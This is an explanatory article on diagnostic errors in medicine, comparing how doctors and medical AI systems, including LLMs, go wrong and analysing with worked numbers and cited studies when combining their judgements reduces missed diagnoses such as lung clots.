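# How AI and Doctors Correct Each Other's Errors in Life-Critical Medical Decisions

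## How doctors and medical AI systems go wrong

A diagnostic error is a missed disease, a wrong diagnosis, or a correct diagnosis that comes so late that the delay harms the patient. Researchers identify these errors by checking the diagnosis against the best evidence that turns up later, such as a scan, an operation or an autopsy. Doctors make diagnostic errors, and so do the artificial intelligence (AI) systems that hospitals now use alongside them. Some of these systems analyze scans, and some compute a risk score from a patient's record. Others are large language models (LLMs), which are trained on text and can propose diagnoses and next steps from a case description. Doctors and AI systems do not always fail on the same patients, so each might be able to correct the other's errors.

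In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a 70-year-old man with known heart failure comes to an emergency department short of breath. The cause may be his heart or a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot lodged in the lung. An embolism can kill him, but doctors can treat it once they know it is there.

### The toll of diagnostic error

Papers on medical AI often open with the estimate that 795,000 people in the United States die or become permanently disabled each year after a diagnostic error. The estimate comes from *Burden of serious harms from diagnostic error in the USA* (Newman-Toker, Nassery and colleagues, 2023), which multiplied the yearly number of new cases of each of 15 dangerous diseases by the share that doctors miss or diagnose late, and then by the share of those errors that end in death or permanent disability. Clots in the veins, the category that includes the man's possible lung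 clot, accounted for about 320,000 cases. Doctors miss 20.4% of these (65,000), and about 35,000 patients are seriously harmed.

The 15 diseases are all vascular events, infections or cancers, and adding the other diseases of those kinds brought the total to 603,000. In earlier clinical studies, those three groups accounted for 75.8% of serious harms, so the team divided 603,000 by 0.758 to get 795,000, of which 371,000 were deaths and 424,000 were disabilities. Infections account for 34.0% of the harm, vascular events for 28.6% and cancers for 13.2%. Five diseases (stroke, sepsis, pneumonia, clots in the veins and lung cancer) account for 38.7%. The share of cases missed ranges from 1.5% for heart attacks to 62.1% for spinal abscesses.

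The total is uncertain. The team's plausible range runs from 598,000 to 1,023,000, and the figure drops to 549,000 if one counts only the main diagnosis on each hospital record. In *How safe is the diagnostic process in healthcare?* (2023), an editorial in the same journal, Marang-van de Mheen, Thomas and Graber argued that the lower figure is probably closer to the truth. They also questioned the estimate of harm per error, which rests on five studies with 374 serious harms among 1,216 errors. Two of those studies asked doctors to recall an error, and doctors are more likely to remember the ones that did serious harm. Five of the disease-specific miss rates come from a government-commissioned review of emergency departments. Emergency physicians protested loudly against that review, as ACEP Now's *Report on ED Diagnostic Errors Sparks Controversy* (2023) recounts, but mostly over its national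 totals. Half a million is the safer estimate, though still a very large number, and it leaves out the harm from false alarms and needless treatment.

Measured error rates depend heavily on what counts as an error. *Potential Diagnostic Error for Emergency Conditions, Mortality, and Healthy Days at Home* (Lin, Burke and colleagues, 2025) estimated that, after subtracting unrelated visits, 4.0% of older Americans admitted to hospital with a lung clot had been sent home by an emergency department in the previous nine days. That is a fifth of the 20.4% above, but the method does not count clots that a family doctor missed or that hospital staff took days to find in a patient already on the ward. For sepsis, the review *Diagnostic Errors in Sepsis* found published rates from 0.57% to 86.2%. Reviewers can disagree even when they have full records. In *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors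 of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients* (Marx, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026), two trained internists reviewed the files of 347 Swiss hospital patients and ended up with errors in 52 of them (15%), but they had independently agreed on only 18.

### How doctors err

The man's trouble may start at triage, before he sees a doctor, when a nurse types "shortness of breath" as the reason for his visit and may add "heart failure". *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making* (Ly, Shekelle and Song, 2023) compared the two wordings across 108,019 visits to US veterans' emergency departments by breathless patients with known heart failure. After adjustment for differences between the patients, doctors tested 13.4% for a lung clot when the note did not name heart failure. When it did, they tested only 8.8%, and the tests they ordered came about 15 minutes later. Yet the share of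 patients found to have a clot within a month was nearly the same (1.2% with heart failure in the note and 1.1% without), so doctors were slower to find the clots when the note named heart failure. Psychologists call this anchoring, which means fixing on a first impression and adjusting too little afterwards. The wording may not be the whole cause, since a patient who tells the nurse his heart is causing problems again probably tells the doctor too.

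Recent cases also affect doctors' judgement. *The Influence of the Availability Heuristic on Physicians in the Emergency Department* (Ly, 2021), a study of 7,370 emergency doctors, found that in the ten days after diagnosing a blood clot in a patient's lung, doctors tested other breathless patients for one about 15% more often. They then gradually returned to their usual rate. Ly could not tell whether the extra tests were wasteful or made up for too little testing before.

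Fatigue is easiest to study in radiology, where a second reading reveals mistakes in the first. The review *Fatigue in radiology* describes a study by Ruutiainen and colleagues, who checked 8,062 images that ten trainees had read on shifts of more than ten hours. The major discrepancy rate was 2% in the last two hours of a shift and 1% earlier. *Challenges of after-hours pediatric imaging* reviews studies in which errors peak between the tenth and twelfth hours of a shift, and the major discrepancy rate for MRI and CT angiography (the kind of scan that shows a lung clot) rises from 0.15% by day to 0.23% overnight. However, the hospital in *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists* saw no rise at night, perhaps because its night staff had fewer reports to write per hour and strict rest rules.

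Sometimes the information that would settle a diagnosis is missing, and suspecting a lung clot too strongly can be as dangerous as not suspecting it enough. One of the Swiss patients had a fever, a red, swollen leg and a blood test that suggested a clot, but an iodine allergy ruled out the usual scan. The doctors started blood thinners in case there was a clot in the lung and planned a different test. When the patient got worse overnight, they blamed the suspected clot. The real cause was a tissue-destroying infection, and surgeons had to operate the next morning.

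Other errors happen when doctors fail to follow up. Doctors had paused another patient's blood thinners ahead of a bowel procedure. Three days later the patient had sharp chest pain and falling oxygen. The team suspected pneumonia, saw a clear X-ray and decided to watch. A scan showed clots in both lungs, but only after the patient had fainted. Across their 52 patients, Marx and colleagues found that doctors had failed or been slow to consider the right diagnosis in 40, to order a needed test in 31 and to act on an important examination finding in 30. The average error had 6.7 contributing factors, so a single cause usually doesn't explain an error. *Diagnostic error in the emergency department*, which draws on national incident reports, found similar causes, including tests that staff did not order, misread or did not follow up. Eight of the 128 reports of severe harm or death concerned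 a lung clot.

Doctors cannot prevent all diagnostic errors by learning to notice their own biases. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review by Sánchez (2026), reports that gaps in knowledge contribute about as much to diagnostic failure as bias does, and that training aimed only at bias has had inconsistent results. This makes a second opinion from an AI system, which does not tire, appealing.

### How AI systems err

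A program that reads scans learns from large numbers of labelled examples, and it stays accurate only for patients and equipment similar to those in the examples. Nina Kottler, an AI officer at a radiology company, gives Knowable Magazine the example of a tool that is wrong on 30% of scans in which the patient moved. A program's accuracy can also fall unnoticed as a hospital's patients change.

Programs can also learn misleading cues, which engineers call shortcuts, from their training data. If most of the training scans with clots came from one hospital, the program may learn to recognise that hospital's scanner, which works well in testing but fails elsewhere. The labels can be wrong too. If "clot" in the training data means that a doctor diagnosed a clot, every patient whose clot the doctors missed is labelled healthy, and the program learns the doctors' mistakes along with their skill.

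*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) collects evidence for four ways that LLMs in particular can fail. A model may fabricate content, such as a nonexistent guideline. Its accuracy can change when the same facts come in a different order, say with the man's heart failure mentioned last instead of first. It may go along with a false premise. If a doctor asks which heart drug to give "since the normal heart tracing rules out a clot", the model may recommend a drug without pointing out that a normal tracing does not rule out a clot. It may also give different answers when asked the same question twice, whereas a conventional scan-reading program gives the same output for the same image. These failures are hard to spot at the bedside because a confident wrong answer reads much like a right one. The studies date from 2023 to 2025, so newer models may well fail in these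 ways less often.

LLMs can anchor on early information as doctors do. They learn largely from what people have written, so they may have picked up the habits that mislead doctors. But as Amoei and colleagues point out, a doctor and a model can both be prone to anchoring and still make that error with different patients.

### Where AI enters the decision

An AI system can come into the man's care at four points, and its mistakes have different consequences at each.

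An AI system can sort cases before a doctor sees them, for example by moving a suspicious scan to the top of the radiologist's queue. If it wrongly ranks a scan as routine, a doctor still reads it, but perhaps hours later. AI can also advise during the decision, as when an emergency doctor types a patient's symptoms into an LLM. The advice may correct the doctor's mistake, but it may also cause one, because people sometimes accept a wrong machine recommendation that they would otherwise have rejected (automation bias). Finally, AI can check the finished report against the scan and flag any disagreement. By then the doctor has recorded an independent opinion, but doctors soon start to ignore a system that raises too many false alarms.

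Finally, an AI system can decide alone, though this is rarer. Sánchez describes a trial in 900 people with diabetes in which a program looked for diabetic eye disease without a specialist also reading the images. It caught 87.2% of those with the disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without. Because no one is there to catch such a system's errors, patients depend entirely on its accuracy.

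### Counting the errors

Those two percentages are the sensitivity and the specificity, and both are hard to interpret without the prevalence. Suppose a program screens 10,000 breathless emergency patients for a lung clot. In Ly's data, emergency doctors diagnosed a clot in 1.2% of such visits, so assume 120 of these patients have one. Assume also, for illustration, that the program's sensitivity and specificity are both 90%.

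| | Clot | No clot | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program raises an alarm | 108 | 988 | 1,096 |
| Program gives the all-clear | 12 | 8,892 | 8,904 |
| Total | 120 | 9,880 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of sick patients whom the program flags (108 of 120). Specificity is the share of healthy patients whom it clears (8,892 of 9,880). Prevalence is the share of all patients who have the disease (120 of 10,000). Because the disease is rare, only about one alarm in ten is right, and a doctor who has seen nine false alarms may dismiss the tenth. If 20% of the patients had a clot, about 69% of the same program's alarms would be right. Accuracy is a poor guide here because a program that cleared everybody would miss every clot but still be right for 98.8% of these patients, compared with 90% for the program in the table.

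Lowering the alarm threshold would catch some of the 12 missed clots but cause more false alarms. Newman-Toker and colleagues do not consider this an improvement in diagnosis, and want tools that raise both sensitivity and specificity.

With a doctor and an AI system judging the same patient there are four possible outcomes. Amoei and colleagues give a worked example with 1,000 invented cases:

- Both are right: 845 cases.
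- Only the doctor is right: 60 cases. The danger is that the doctor gives way.
- Only the AI is right: 80 cases. These are the doctor's errors that the AI could correct, if the doctor listens.
- Both are wrong: 15 cases. Here agreement is false comfort, although two wrong answers can also differ (heart failure from one, pneumonia from the other), and then the disagreement is at least a warning.

In this example, always following the doctor would produce 95 errors, and always following the AI would produce 75. Choosing correctly whenever only one of them is wrong would leave 15 errors, the cases where both are wrong. Nearly all the possible gain therefore lies in the 140 cases where one of the two is right and nobody yet knows which.

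The 15 shared errors, called the error overlap, are the fewest that would remain even if the doctors and the AI corrected all of each other's other mistakes. This is about twice as many as one would expect if the two made mistakes independently. An excess like this is plausible because some cases are hard for both. In breast screening, for example, the tumours that radiologists find difficult tend to be difficult for AI too. Overall accuracy doesn't measure this overlap, so two programs can each be right 90% of the time even if one makes the same mistakes as the doctors and the other catches what they miss.

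Theory can show how much a doctor and an AI system could gain by working together, under stated assumptions. Simulations on archived cases can test this on real mistakes, but they don't include doctors reacting to the advice. Controlled experiments show how doctors react, usually on cases where no patient is at risk. Randomised trials show whether patients fare better. Observing systems in everyday use can reveal failures that trials miss, but it is much worse at proving what caused them.

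## Theory: when two fallible judgements are safer than one

The simplest way to combine a doctor and an AI system is to have both judge every patient and to decide in advance what happens when they disagree. A hospital could act, for example by ordering a scan or starting a drug, whenever either of them raises an alarm, or only when both do. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, call these policies diagnostic alertness and diagnostic scepticism. Plainer names are the either rule and the both rule.

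### The either rule and the both rule

Suppose a doctor sees 10,000 breathless patients, 500 of whom (5%) have a lung clot. That share is higher than in Ly's data, as it might be if triage had already sent the least worrying patients elsewhere. The doctor's sensitivity is 80%, so 100 clots are missed. The AI's sensitivity is 85%, so it misses 75. Both have a specificity of 90%, so each raises 950 false alarms among the 9,500 patients without a clot.

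Suppose also that their errors are independent, so the AI is equally likely to miss a clot whether or not the doctor missed it. The AI then misses 15% of the 100 clots the doctor missed, leaving 15 that neither finds. The rest of the table follows from the same kind of multiplication.

| Who raises an alarm | Clot | No clot | Chance of a clot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 340 | 95 | 78% |
| Only the AI | 85 | 855 | 9.0% |
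| Only the doctor | 60 | 855 | 6.6% |
| Neither | 15 | 7,695 | 0.2% |

Under the either rule, the hospital misses 15 clots instead of the 100 that the doctor would miss alone, but false alarms rise from 950 to 1,805. The both rule cuts false alarms to 95 but misses 160 clots, more than the doctor or the AI would miss alone.

Agreement between independent judges is strong evidence, most of all when the disease is rare. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one patient in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each catch 70% of cases and raise false alarms on 1% of healthy people. One alarm raises the chance of disease to only 6.5%, which may be too low to justify treatment, but two alarms raise it to 83.1%.

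These results assume that the AI and the doctor make errors independently. The either rule misses exactly the clots that both of them miss, so its benefit depends on how much their errors overlap among sick patients. If they shared errors at about twice the rate expected by chance, as in the invented example from Amoei and colleagues, the rule would miss 30 clots instead of 15. If the doctor missed every clot that the AI misses, the rule would miss 75, as many as the AI alone, and all the doctor's extra alarms would be false.

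Overlap among healthy patients, by contrast, reduces needless scans under the either rule, because two false alarms about the same person lead to one scan instead of two. But it increases needless scans under the both rule, which lets through only the false alarms that the AI and the doctor share. If overlap is complete among both sick and healthy patients, the either rule gives the same results as the AI alone, and the both rule gives the same results as the doctor alone. A hospital that knows only the sensitivities and specificities therefore cannot tell whether the either rule will miss 15 clots, 75 or none.

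### How many false alarms a missed clot is worth

Whether 15 missed clots and 1,805 false alarms are better than 75 and 950 depends on how bad each kind of error is. Let p be the probability that a patient has the disease, F the harm of a false alarm and M the harm of a miss. Acting does harm only if the patient is healthy, so its expected harm is (1 − p) × F. Failing to act does harm only if the patient is sick, so its expected harm is p × M. Acting is the safer choice when p × M is larger than (1 − p) × F, which rearranges to:

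p > F / (F + M)

If a miss is 20 times worse than a false alarm, the threshold is 1/21, or about 4.8%. This is the treatment threshold of the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives it as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the net harm of treating a healthy one. A sick patient loses B through a miss, and a healthy patient suffers H through a false alarm, so B/H is 20 in this example.

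In the table above, a lone alarm from the doctor means a 6.6% chance of a clot, and a lone alarm from the AI means a 9.0% chance. Both are above the 4.8% threshold, so the hospital should act on either. If a miss were only 12 times worse than a false alarm, the threshold would be 7.7%, and the hospital should act on the AI's lone alarms but not the doctor's, which is the same as following the AI. If a miss were less than about 10 times worse, neither lone alarm would be worth acting on, and the both rule would be best.

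The next table counts a false alarm as one unit of harm and a missed clot as 20.

| Arrangement | Missed clots | False alarms | Accuracy | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor alone | 100 | 950 | 89.5% | 2,950 |
| AI alone | 75 | 950 | 89.8% | 2,450 |
| Either rule | 15 | 1,805 | 81.8% | 2,105 |
| Both rule | 160 | 95 | 97.5% | 3,295 |

The both rule is by far the most accurate arrangement and also the most harmful. Its accuracy is misleading, like that of a program that clears everybody. The either rule is the least accurate but does the least harm, though its lead over the AI alone shrinks as the doctor and the AI miss more of the same cases. With 30 shared misses, its harm score rises to 2,405, barely below the AI's 2,450, and with 33 or more (and the same number of false alarms), the AI alone is safer.

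Most research on doctors working with AI aims for complementarity, meaning the two together are more accurate than either alone. The both rule achieves this here by almost eight percentage points, but it would be a bad choice for the patients. *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) points out other gaps in the measure. Two poor performers can achieve complementarity just by being less bad together. An overall gain can hide a loss for one group of patients, and the measure doesn't account for the size of the gain or the doctor's time it takes. It also depends on knowing the right answers, so doctors can use it to assess past cases but not to decide whose judgement to trust in the next one.

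The ratio of 20 also depends on the patient. Djulbegovic and colleagues multiply the harm of treatment by a weight for how much the patient minds it. For a patient who minds a serious bleed twice as much as the standard calculation assumes, the treatment threshold doubles from 4.8% to 9.5%. That is higher than the probability of disease when only the AI or only the doctor raises the alarm, so the both rule would suit this patient even though the either rule suits most others.

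The formula assumes that the chance of disease and the harm of disease are separate quantities. This assumption fails when the disease is itself the event that treatment should prevent, such as a second clot in someone who has already had one. The formula then counts the same event twice, so Djulbegovic and colleagues take the underlying condition as certain and compare the risk of another clot with a different threshold, the harm of treatment divided by the share of events it prevents. They also note that clinicians have made little use of the original model, typically because its thresholds look implausibly far from the ones they act on.

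In practice an alarm usually leads to a test before any treatment. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives two thresholds for the probability of disease from the test's reliability and risks and the treatment's benefits and risks. The doctor should neither test nor treat below the lower threshold, test between the two, and treat without testing above the upper one. A patient with only one alarm could easily fall between the thresholds, in which case the disagreement is a reason to order a scan. A patient with two alarms might be above the upper threshold.

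### When the doctor has the last word

Few hospitals would bind their doctors to a fixed rule. More often the doctor forms an opinion, sees the AI's and then decides. For questions with two possible answers, Campagner and colleagues worked out when this process is more accurate than the doctor or the AI alone.

They describe each case with three digits, for the doctor's first judgement, the AI's judgement and the final decision, in that order. A 1 means right and a 0 means wrong. Four of the eight patterns are disagreements:

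- 101: the doctor was right, the AI was wrong, and the doctor rightly overrode it.
- 010: the doctor was wrong, the AI was right, and the doctor wrongly overrode it.
- 011: the doctor was wrong, the AI was right, and the doctor switched.
- 100: the doctor was right, the AI was wrong, and the doctor gave way. This is automation bias.

Human correction holds when 101 is more common than 010, meaning that the AI is wrong more often than right when the doctor overrides it. AI correction holds when 011 is more common than 100, meaning that the doctor's first judgement is wrong more often than right when the doctor switches to the AI's answer. Campagner and colleagues proved that if the final decision always keeps an answer that the doctor and the AI agree on, complementarity holds exactly when both conditions hold.

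The proof is by subtraction. The final decision is right in patterns 101, 011 and 111, and the AI is right in 010, 011 and 111. Patterns 011 and 111 are in both lists and cancel out. The final decisions are therefore more accurate than the AI exactly when 101, where the doctor rightly keeps a judgement the AI disagrees with, is more common than 010, where the doctor wrongly keeps one. By the same subtraction, they are more accurate than the doctor's first judgements exactly when 011, where the doctor rightly switches to the AI's answer, is more common than 100, where the doctor wrongly switches. If the AI is more accurate than the doctor, only the first comparison, human correction, needs checking, because a team that beats the AI also beats the doctor.

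The theorem is a mathematical result, so no dataset could contradict it, but it is useful for locating a failure. Campagner and colleagues applied it to seven clinical datasets in which doctors gave a diagnosis before and after seeing the AI's opinion.

| Dataset | Doctors | AI | Team | Overrides, right / wrong | Switches, right / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 / 238 | 46 / 21 |
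| Heart tracings (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 / 102 | 71 / 12 |
| Gut bleeding risk, video | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 / 649 | 376 / 75 |
| Small-bowel inflammation, video | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 / 350 | 184 / 61 |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 / 9 | 38 / 5 |
| Ulcerative colitis, video | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 / 345 | 174 / 141 |
| Colorectal growths, video | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 / 251 | 827 / 540 |

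AI correction held in all seven, but human correction failed in the first four. On the knee scans, 12 radiologists overrode the AI rightly 202 times and wrongly 238 times. They switched their answers rightly 46 times and wrongly 21 times, which raised their accuracy from 76% to 77%, still below the 80% they would have reached by always following the AI.

The AI might not have been safer than the radiologists, because the counts do not separate missed injuries from false alarms. If the 202 right overrides mostly caught injuries the AI had missed, and the 238 wrong ones mostly led to needless follow-up, the radiologists would have done less harm than the AI despite their lower score.

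On the colorectal videos, right overrides outnumbered wrong ones by 954 to 251, and right switches outnumbered wrong ones by 827 to 540. The simple theorem does not strictly apply, because in 418 cases the doctor and the AI agreed at first but the final diagnosis was different (245 times for the better and 173 times for the worse). Campagner and colleagues' general version covers these cases by adding the difference, here 72, to both margins. Out of about 10,600 judgements, the team was therefore right in 775 more than the AI and 359 more than the doctors alone.

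The design of the original experiment makes these results look weaker. *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making* (Reverberi, Rigon and colleagues, 2022) reports that 21 endoscopists judged 504 clips without the AI's diagnosis, then again with it at least two weeks later. Some answers may therefore have changed for reasons unrelated to the AI.

The AI's score of 73% is also harsh, because it counts as an error every case in which the endoscopist read the AI's changing on-screen output as uncertain or did not notice it. Such cases make up about half of the AI's errors, so many of the 954 overrides probably rejected no clear recommendation. When Reverberi and colleagues had a program interpret the output instead, and still counted "uncertain" as wrong, the AI scored 79.3%, less than a percentage point below the team. When the endoscopists read the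 output as a definite answer, that answer was right 84.9% of the time, though those clips may have been easier.

The endoscopists did use the AI selectively, however. When they had first disagreed with it, they switched to its answer 89% of the time if it seemed very confident and 28% of the time if it seemed very unsure. Its apparent confidence was a good guide to its accuracy. Doctors need some cue like this to correct an AI, because a doctor who overrides it at random will be wrong more often than right whenever the AI is more accurate than the doctor.

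### The dominance trap

In all four datasets where the team failed to beat the AI, the AI was more accurate than the doctors. In the three where the team succeeded, the AI was slightly less accurate than the doctors. Campagner and colleagues call this pattern the dominance trap. They suggest that doctors can come to rely on a strong AI and stop looking for its mistakes, so they correct fewer of them.

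The pattern exists, but the counts do not support that explanation. In the four failures, the doctors kept their first judgement in 68% to 87% of their disagreements with the AI. They kept it 85% to 91% of the time when they were right and the AI was wrong, but also 59% to 84% of the time when the AI was right, so their problem was under-reliance. On the knee scans, the AI could have corrected 284 of the radiologists' mistakes, but they accepted only 46 of those corrections.

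The more accurate the AI is, the more often it is right when it and a doctor disagree. In the bleeding-risk videos, it was right in 1,025 of 1,510 disagreements. When the AI is right in most disagreements, doctors who stick to most of their first judgements will make more wrong overrides than right ones, even with no loss of skill or vigilance. To do better than a stronger AI, they have to override it less often and choose those cases better.

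Seven datasets are also too few to establish a general law, and some of the margins are tiny. For small-bowel inflammation, wrong overrides outnumbered right ones by only 14, which could easily be chance. A bigger problem is that five of the seven datasets, including all four failures, used a simulated AI. *Rams, Hounds and White Boxes* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2023), the source of the knee and heart data, used a simulated AI that was 80% accurate on the knee scans and 70% accurate on the heart tracings. Which cases a simulated AI gets wrong, and so how much its errors overlap with the doctors', depends on the design of the experiment. A real program might fail on quite different patients.

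The knee experiment also had more than one outcome. Cabitza and colleagues report that radiologists who gave their own opinion first and then saw the AI's answer scored 84% to 85%, which is better than the AI. When a heat map came with the answer they scored 73% to 80%. The AI's average accuracy was 80% throughout, so its strength alone cannot have caused the failure. (Averaged over the radiologists, these figures come to about 81%, not the 77% in the later paper, so the two sets of totals do not match.)

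### Why no formula can guarantee a gain

If doctors choose badly between their own judgement and the AI's, a hospital might prefer to let a formula choose. A formula based only on average accuracy is not enough, because whichever of the two is right more often overall can still be wrong when they disagree about a particular patient. A better formula might compare the doctor's and the AI's estimates of the probability that the patient has the disease, and follow the more confident one.

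*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proved that this does not solve the problem, even when both parties' estimates are perfectly calibrated. A doctor's estimates are calibrated if, for example, 90% of the patients given a 90% chance of a clot have one. The theorem requires only that a formula never do worse than the less accurate party, which is a much weaker standard than complementarity. The only formulas that meet it follow the same party every time, except when the other party is completely certain.

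A small example, built in the same way as their proof, shows what goes wrong.

| Patients | Doctor's estimate | AI's estimate | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 270 | 90% | 100% | Clot |
| 30 | 90% | 40% | No clot |
| 20 | 100% | 40% | Clot |

The doctor and the AI are both calibrated. The doctor gives 300 patients a 90% chance of having a clot, and 270 of them do. The AI gives 50 of the same patients a 40% chance, and 20 of them have one. If an estimate above 50% counts as a diagnosis of a clot, the doctor is wrong about 30 patients and the AI about 20. Averaging the two estimates puts every patient above 50%, so it is wrong about 30 patients, like the doctor. Following the more confident party gives the same result.

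If we add another 320 patients with the same numbers but swap the doctor's and the AI's estimates, the doctor and the AI would each make 50 errors alone across the 640 patients. Averaging their estimates would produce 60 errors, as would following the more confident of the two. The "both" rule would produce only 40 errors here, but it would fail on a different set of patients.

The doctor's 90% is correct on average over all 300 patients, but the true figure is zero among the 30 to whom the AI gives 40%. Calibration describes each party's estimates separately, whereas combining them with a formula requires knowing what they mean together.

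Certainty is an exception because no further information can change a calibrated estimate of 0% or 100%. One safe arrangement is therefore to put one party in charge and let the other step in only to correct obvious mistakes. Being 95% confident is not enough to justify stepping in, and people who feel certain are often not calibrated. In the colonoscopy experiment, endoscopists who rated their confidence as very high were right about 85% of the time without the AI's diagnosis.

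Independence also offers a solution, since a majority vote of independent judges is more accurate than any one of them if each is right more often than not. But nobody can guarantee that a doctor and an AI err independently. The remaining option is to collect both parties' judgements of the same patients, together with the true diagnoses. A hospital can do this through an audit, and systems that learn which cases to pass to a clinician need the same kind of data.

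The theorem covers yes-or-no questions scored by accuracy. Peng and colleagues leave open what happens under most other ways of scoring errors, which would include counting one miss as equal to 20 false alarms. They show that averaging the two probabilities never does worse than the less accurate party when the score is the squared error of a probability estimate. The theorem is also limited to formulas whose only inputs are the two probabilities. A doctor may know something that neither probability reflects, such as that the patient moved during the scan. This is why Campagner and colleagues let the final decision depend on the details of the case, and why complementarity remains possible in their framework.

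### Counting the same evidence twice

A doctor who hears that the AI agrees should ask what information the AI used. In the first table, an alarm from the doctor raises the chance of a clot from 5% to about 30%, and an independent alarm from the AI raises it further, to 78%. If both alarms come from the same blood test and the AI adds no new information, the chance stays at about 30%. A doctor who treats the AI's alarm as independent evidence will put the chance at 78% and may start blood thinners when a scan was the right next step.

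False reassurance works in the same way. After two independent all-clears, the chance of a clot is 0.2%. If the AI's all-clear only repeats the doctor's, the chance is about 1.2%, six times as high.

Economists use the term correlation neglect for this mistake of treating two sources as independent when they share evidence. Amin and colleagues model it with a large pool of clues about the patient. The doctor and the AI each see some of the clues, and the overlap is the share of the AI's clues that the doctor already has. This overlap of information makes shared errors likely, but it is not the same as error overlap. The doctor in the model knows how accurate the AI is, but combines its estimate with their own as though the two had no clues in common.

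Two quantities then decide whether the advice helps: the value of the new information in it, and the cost of using it wrongly. A doctor who allowed correctly for the overlap could only gain. For a doctor who neglects it, the results depend on how large the overlap is:

- If the doctor already has less than half of the AI's clues, the advice always improves the doctor's judgement, even when the AI is weak.
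- If the overlap is somewhat more than half, a weak AI makes the doctor worse. The advice helps only once the AI is strong enough for the new clues to outweigh the double counting.
- If the overlap is very high, the advised doctor never beats both the unaided doctor and the AI alone. The best choice is whichever of those two is more accurate.

The upper boundary depends on how much the doctor's own clues add to what anyone would know in advance, such as how common the disease is. If the two are equally informative, the boundary is an overlap of 75%. With an overlap of two-thirds, the AI's advice starts to help when its evidence is about two-thirds as strong as the doctor's. Once its evidence is about 1.1 times as strong, the AI does better without the doctor, so the range in which the two are best together is narrow.

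For any overlap above zero, the AI alone eventually performs best in this model if it keeps improving and doctors keep making the same mistake. Amin and colleagues describe automation as ultimately unavoidable under those conditions. This result depends heavily on doctors repeating their mistake, because a doctor who weighs the evidence correctly always improves the diagnosis in the model. The model also treats the diagnosis as a number on a continuous scale and scores it by squared error, so its thresholds do not apply directly to a choice between a miss and a false alarm. Amin and colleagues have not measured the overlap in any clinic.

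Real doctors may also give AI advice too little weight, as did the radiologists who rejected most of the AI's correct advice on knee scans. The model still explains why a more accurate AI can be a worse adviser if its improvement is in what the doctor already does well. Amin and colleagues recommend training AI systems to predict what doctors miss.

A language model that reads only the triage note for the breathless man with heart failure has the same clues as the doctor, including the words that drew attention away from his lungs. If the model also suggests heart failure, the doctor learns very little from its agreement.

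## Simulation on archived cases: pooling opinions and dividing the work

If an archive holds a patient's details, a doctor's diagnosis, an AI's diagnosis and the right answer, a researcher can work out what any rule for combining the two opinions would have decided. Repeating this over thousands of cases replaces the theory's invented error rates with real ones and shows how often the doctor and the AI were wrong about the same patient. It is also cheap and puts nobody at risk.

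The doctors in the archived cases never saw the AI's answer, so a simulation measures how well the two sets of opinions could perform if everyone followed the rule for using them. Real teams may do worse, or occasionally better.

### Pooling lists of diagnoses

A doctor facing the breathless man has more than two possible answers. Doctors usually work with a ranked list of candidate diseases, called a differential diagnosis. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) pooled such lists in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*. They took 2,133 written cases (vignettes) from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where doctors practise on each other's cases, and 40,762 lists from 3,669 physicians, more than half of them still in training. Before anyone else tried a case, its author supplied the correct diagnosis and a panel of editors vetted it. The team gave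 the same case texts to five LLMs (Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4, Mistral Large, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Llama 2 70B) and asked each to rank its five most probable diagnoses.

The team first had to match different names for the same diagnosis, such as "PE", "pulmonary embolism" and "clot in the lung". Their program standardised spelling, plurals and abbreviations, then looked up each diagnosis in SNOMED CT, a medical vocabulary that gives all synonyms of a concept the same number. This found an exact match for 84% of the physicians' diagnoses and 78% of the LLMs'. For the rest, a language model trained on medical text converted each phrase into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and the program picked the closest concept. On the diagnoses that already had an exact match, this second method chose the same concept 99.4% of the time, though these were presumably easier to match.

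Each diagnosis then earns points for its place in each list: 1 for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on. This scoring comes from *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians*, which pooled doctors' opinions without AI. The program multiplies the points by the weight of the participant who wrote the list, adds them up and ranks the diagnoses by their totals. The team learned the weights on a fifth of the cases and tested them on the other four-fifths, repeating this with 50 different splits. A correct diagnosis raises a participant's weight, and raises it more when the rest of the group is wrong. The physicians shared one weight because many had diagnosed only a few cases.

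Suppose the model has a weight of 1.2 and the doctor a weight of 1. For the breathless man, the model ranks heart failure first, embolism second and pneumonia third, while the doctor ranks embolism first and pneumonia second. Heart failure scores 1.2, pneumonia scores 1.2/3 + 1/2 = 0.9, and embolism scores 1.2/2 + 1 = 1.6. Embolism comes out on top because it was the doctor's first choice and the model's second. A less accurate doctor can correct a more accurate model in this way, but a doctor's wrong first choice can win in the same way.

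Four of the five LLMs outperformed the average physician, and a pool of all five beat 85% of the physicians. Combining any of the LLMs with a single physician still gave better results than that LLM alone. Adding an LLM to a group of physicians almost always helped, even when it was the weakest model, which was less accurate than the average physician. A group of physicians gained more from adding one of the two best models than from adding another physician.

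### How often one had the answer when the other did not

The gains depend on the cases where only one list contained the correct diagnosis. The ranges below cover the five LLMs.

| | One physician | Five physicians pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis missing from the physicians' list | 49% | 22% |
| Share of an LLM's misses that the physicians had listed | 30–38% | 55–65% |
| Share of the physicians' misses that an LLM had listed | 31–51% | 17–32% |

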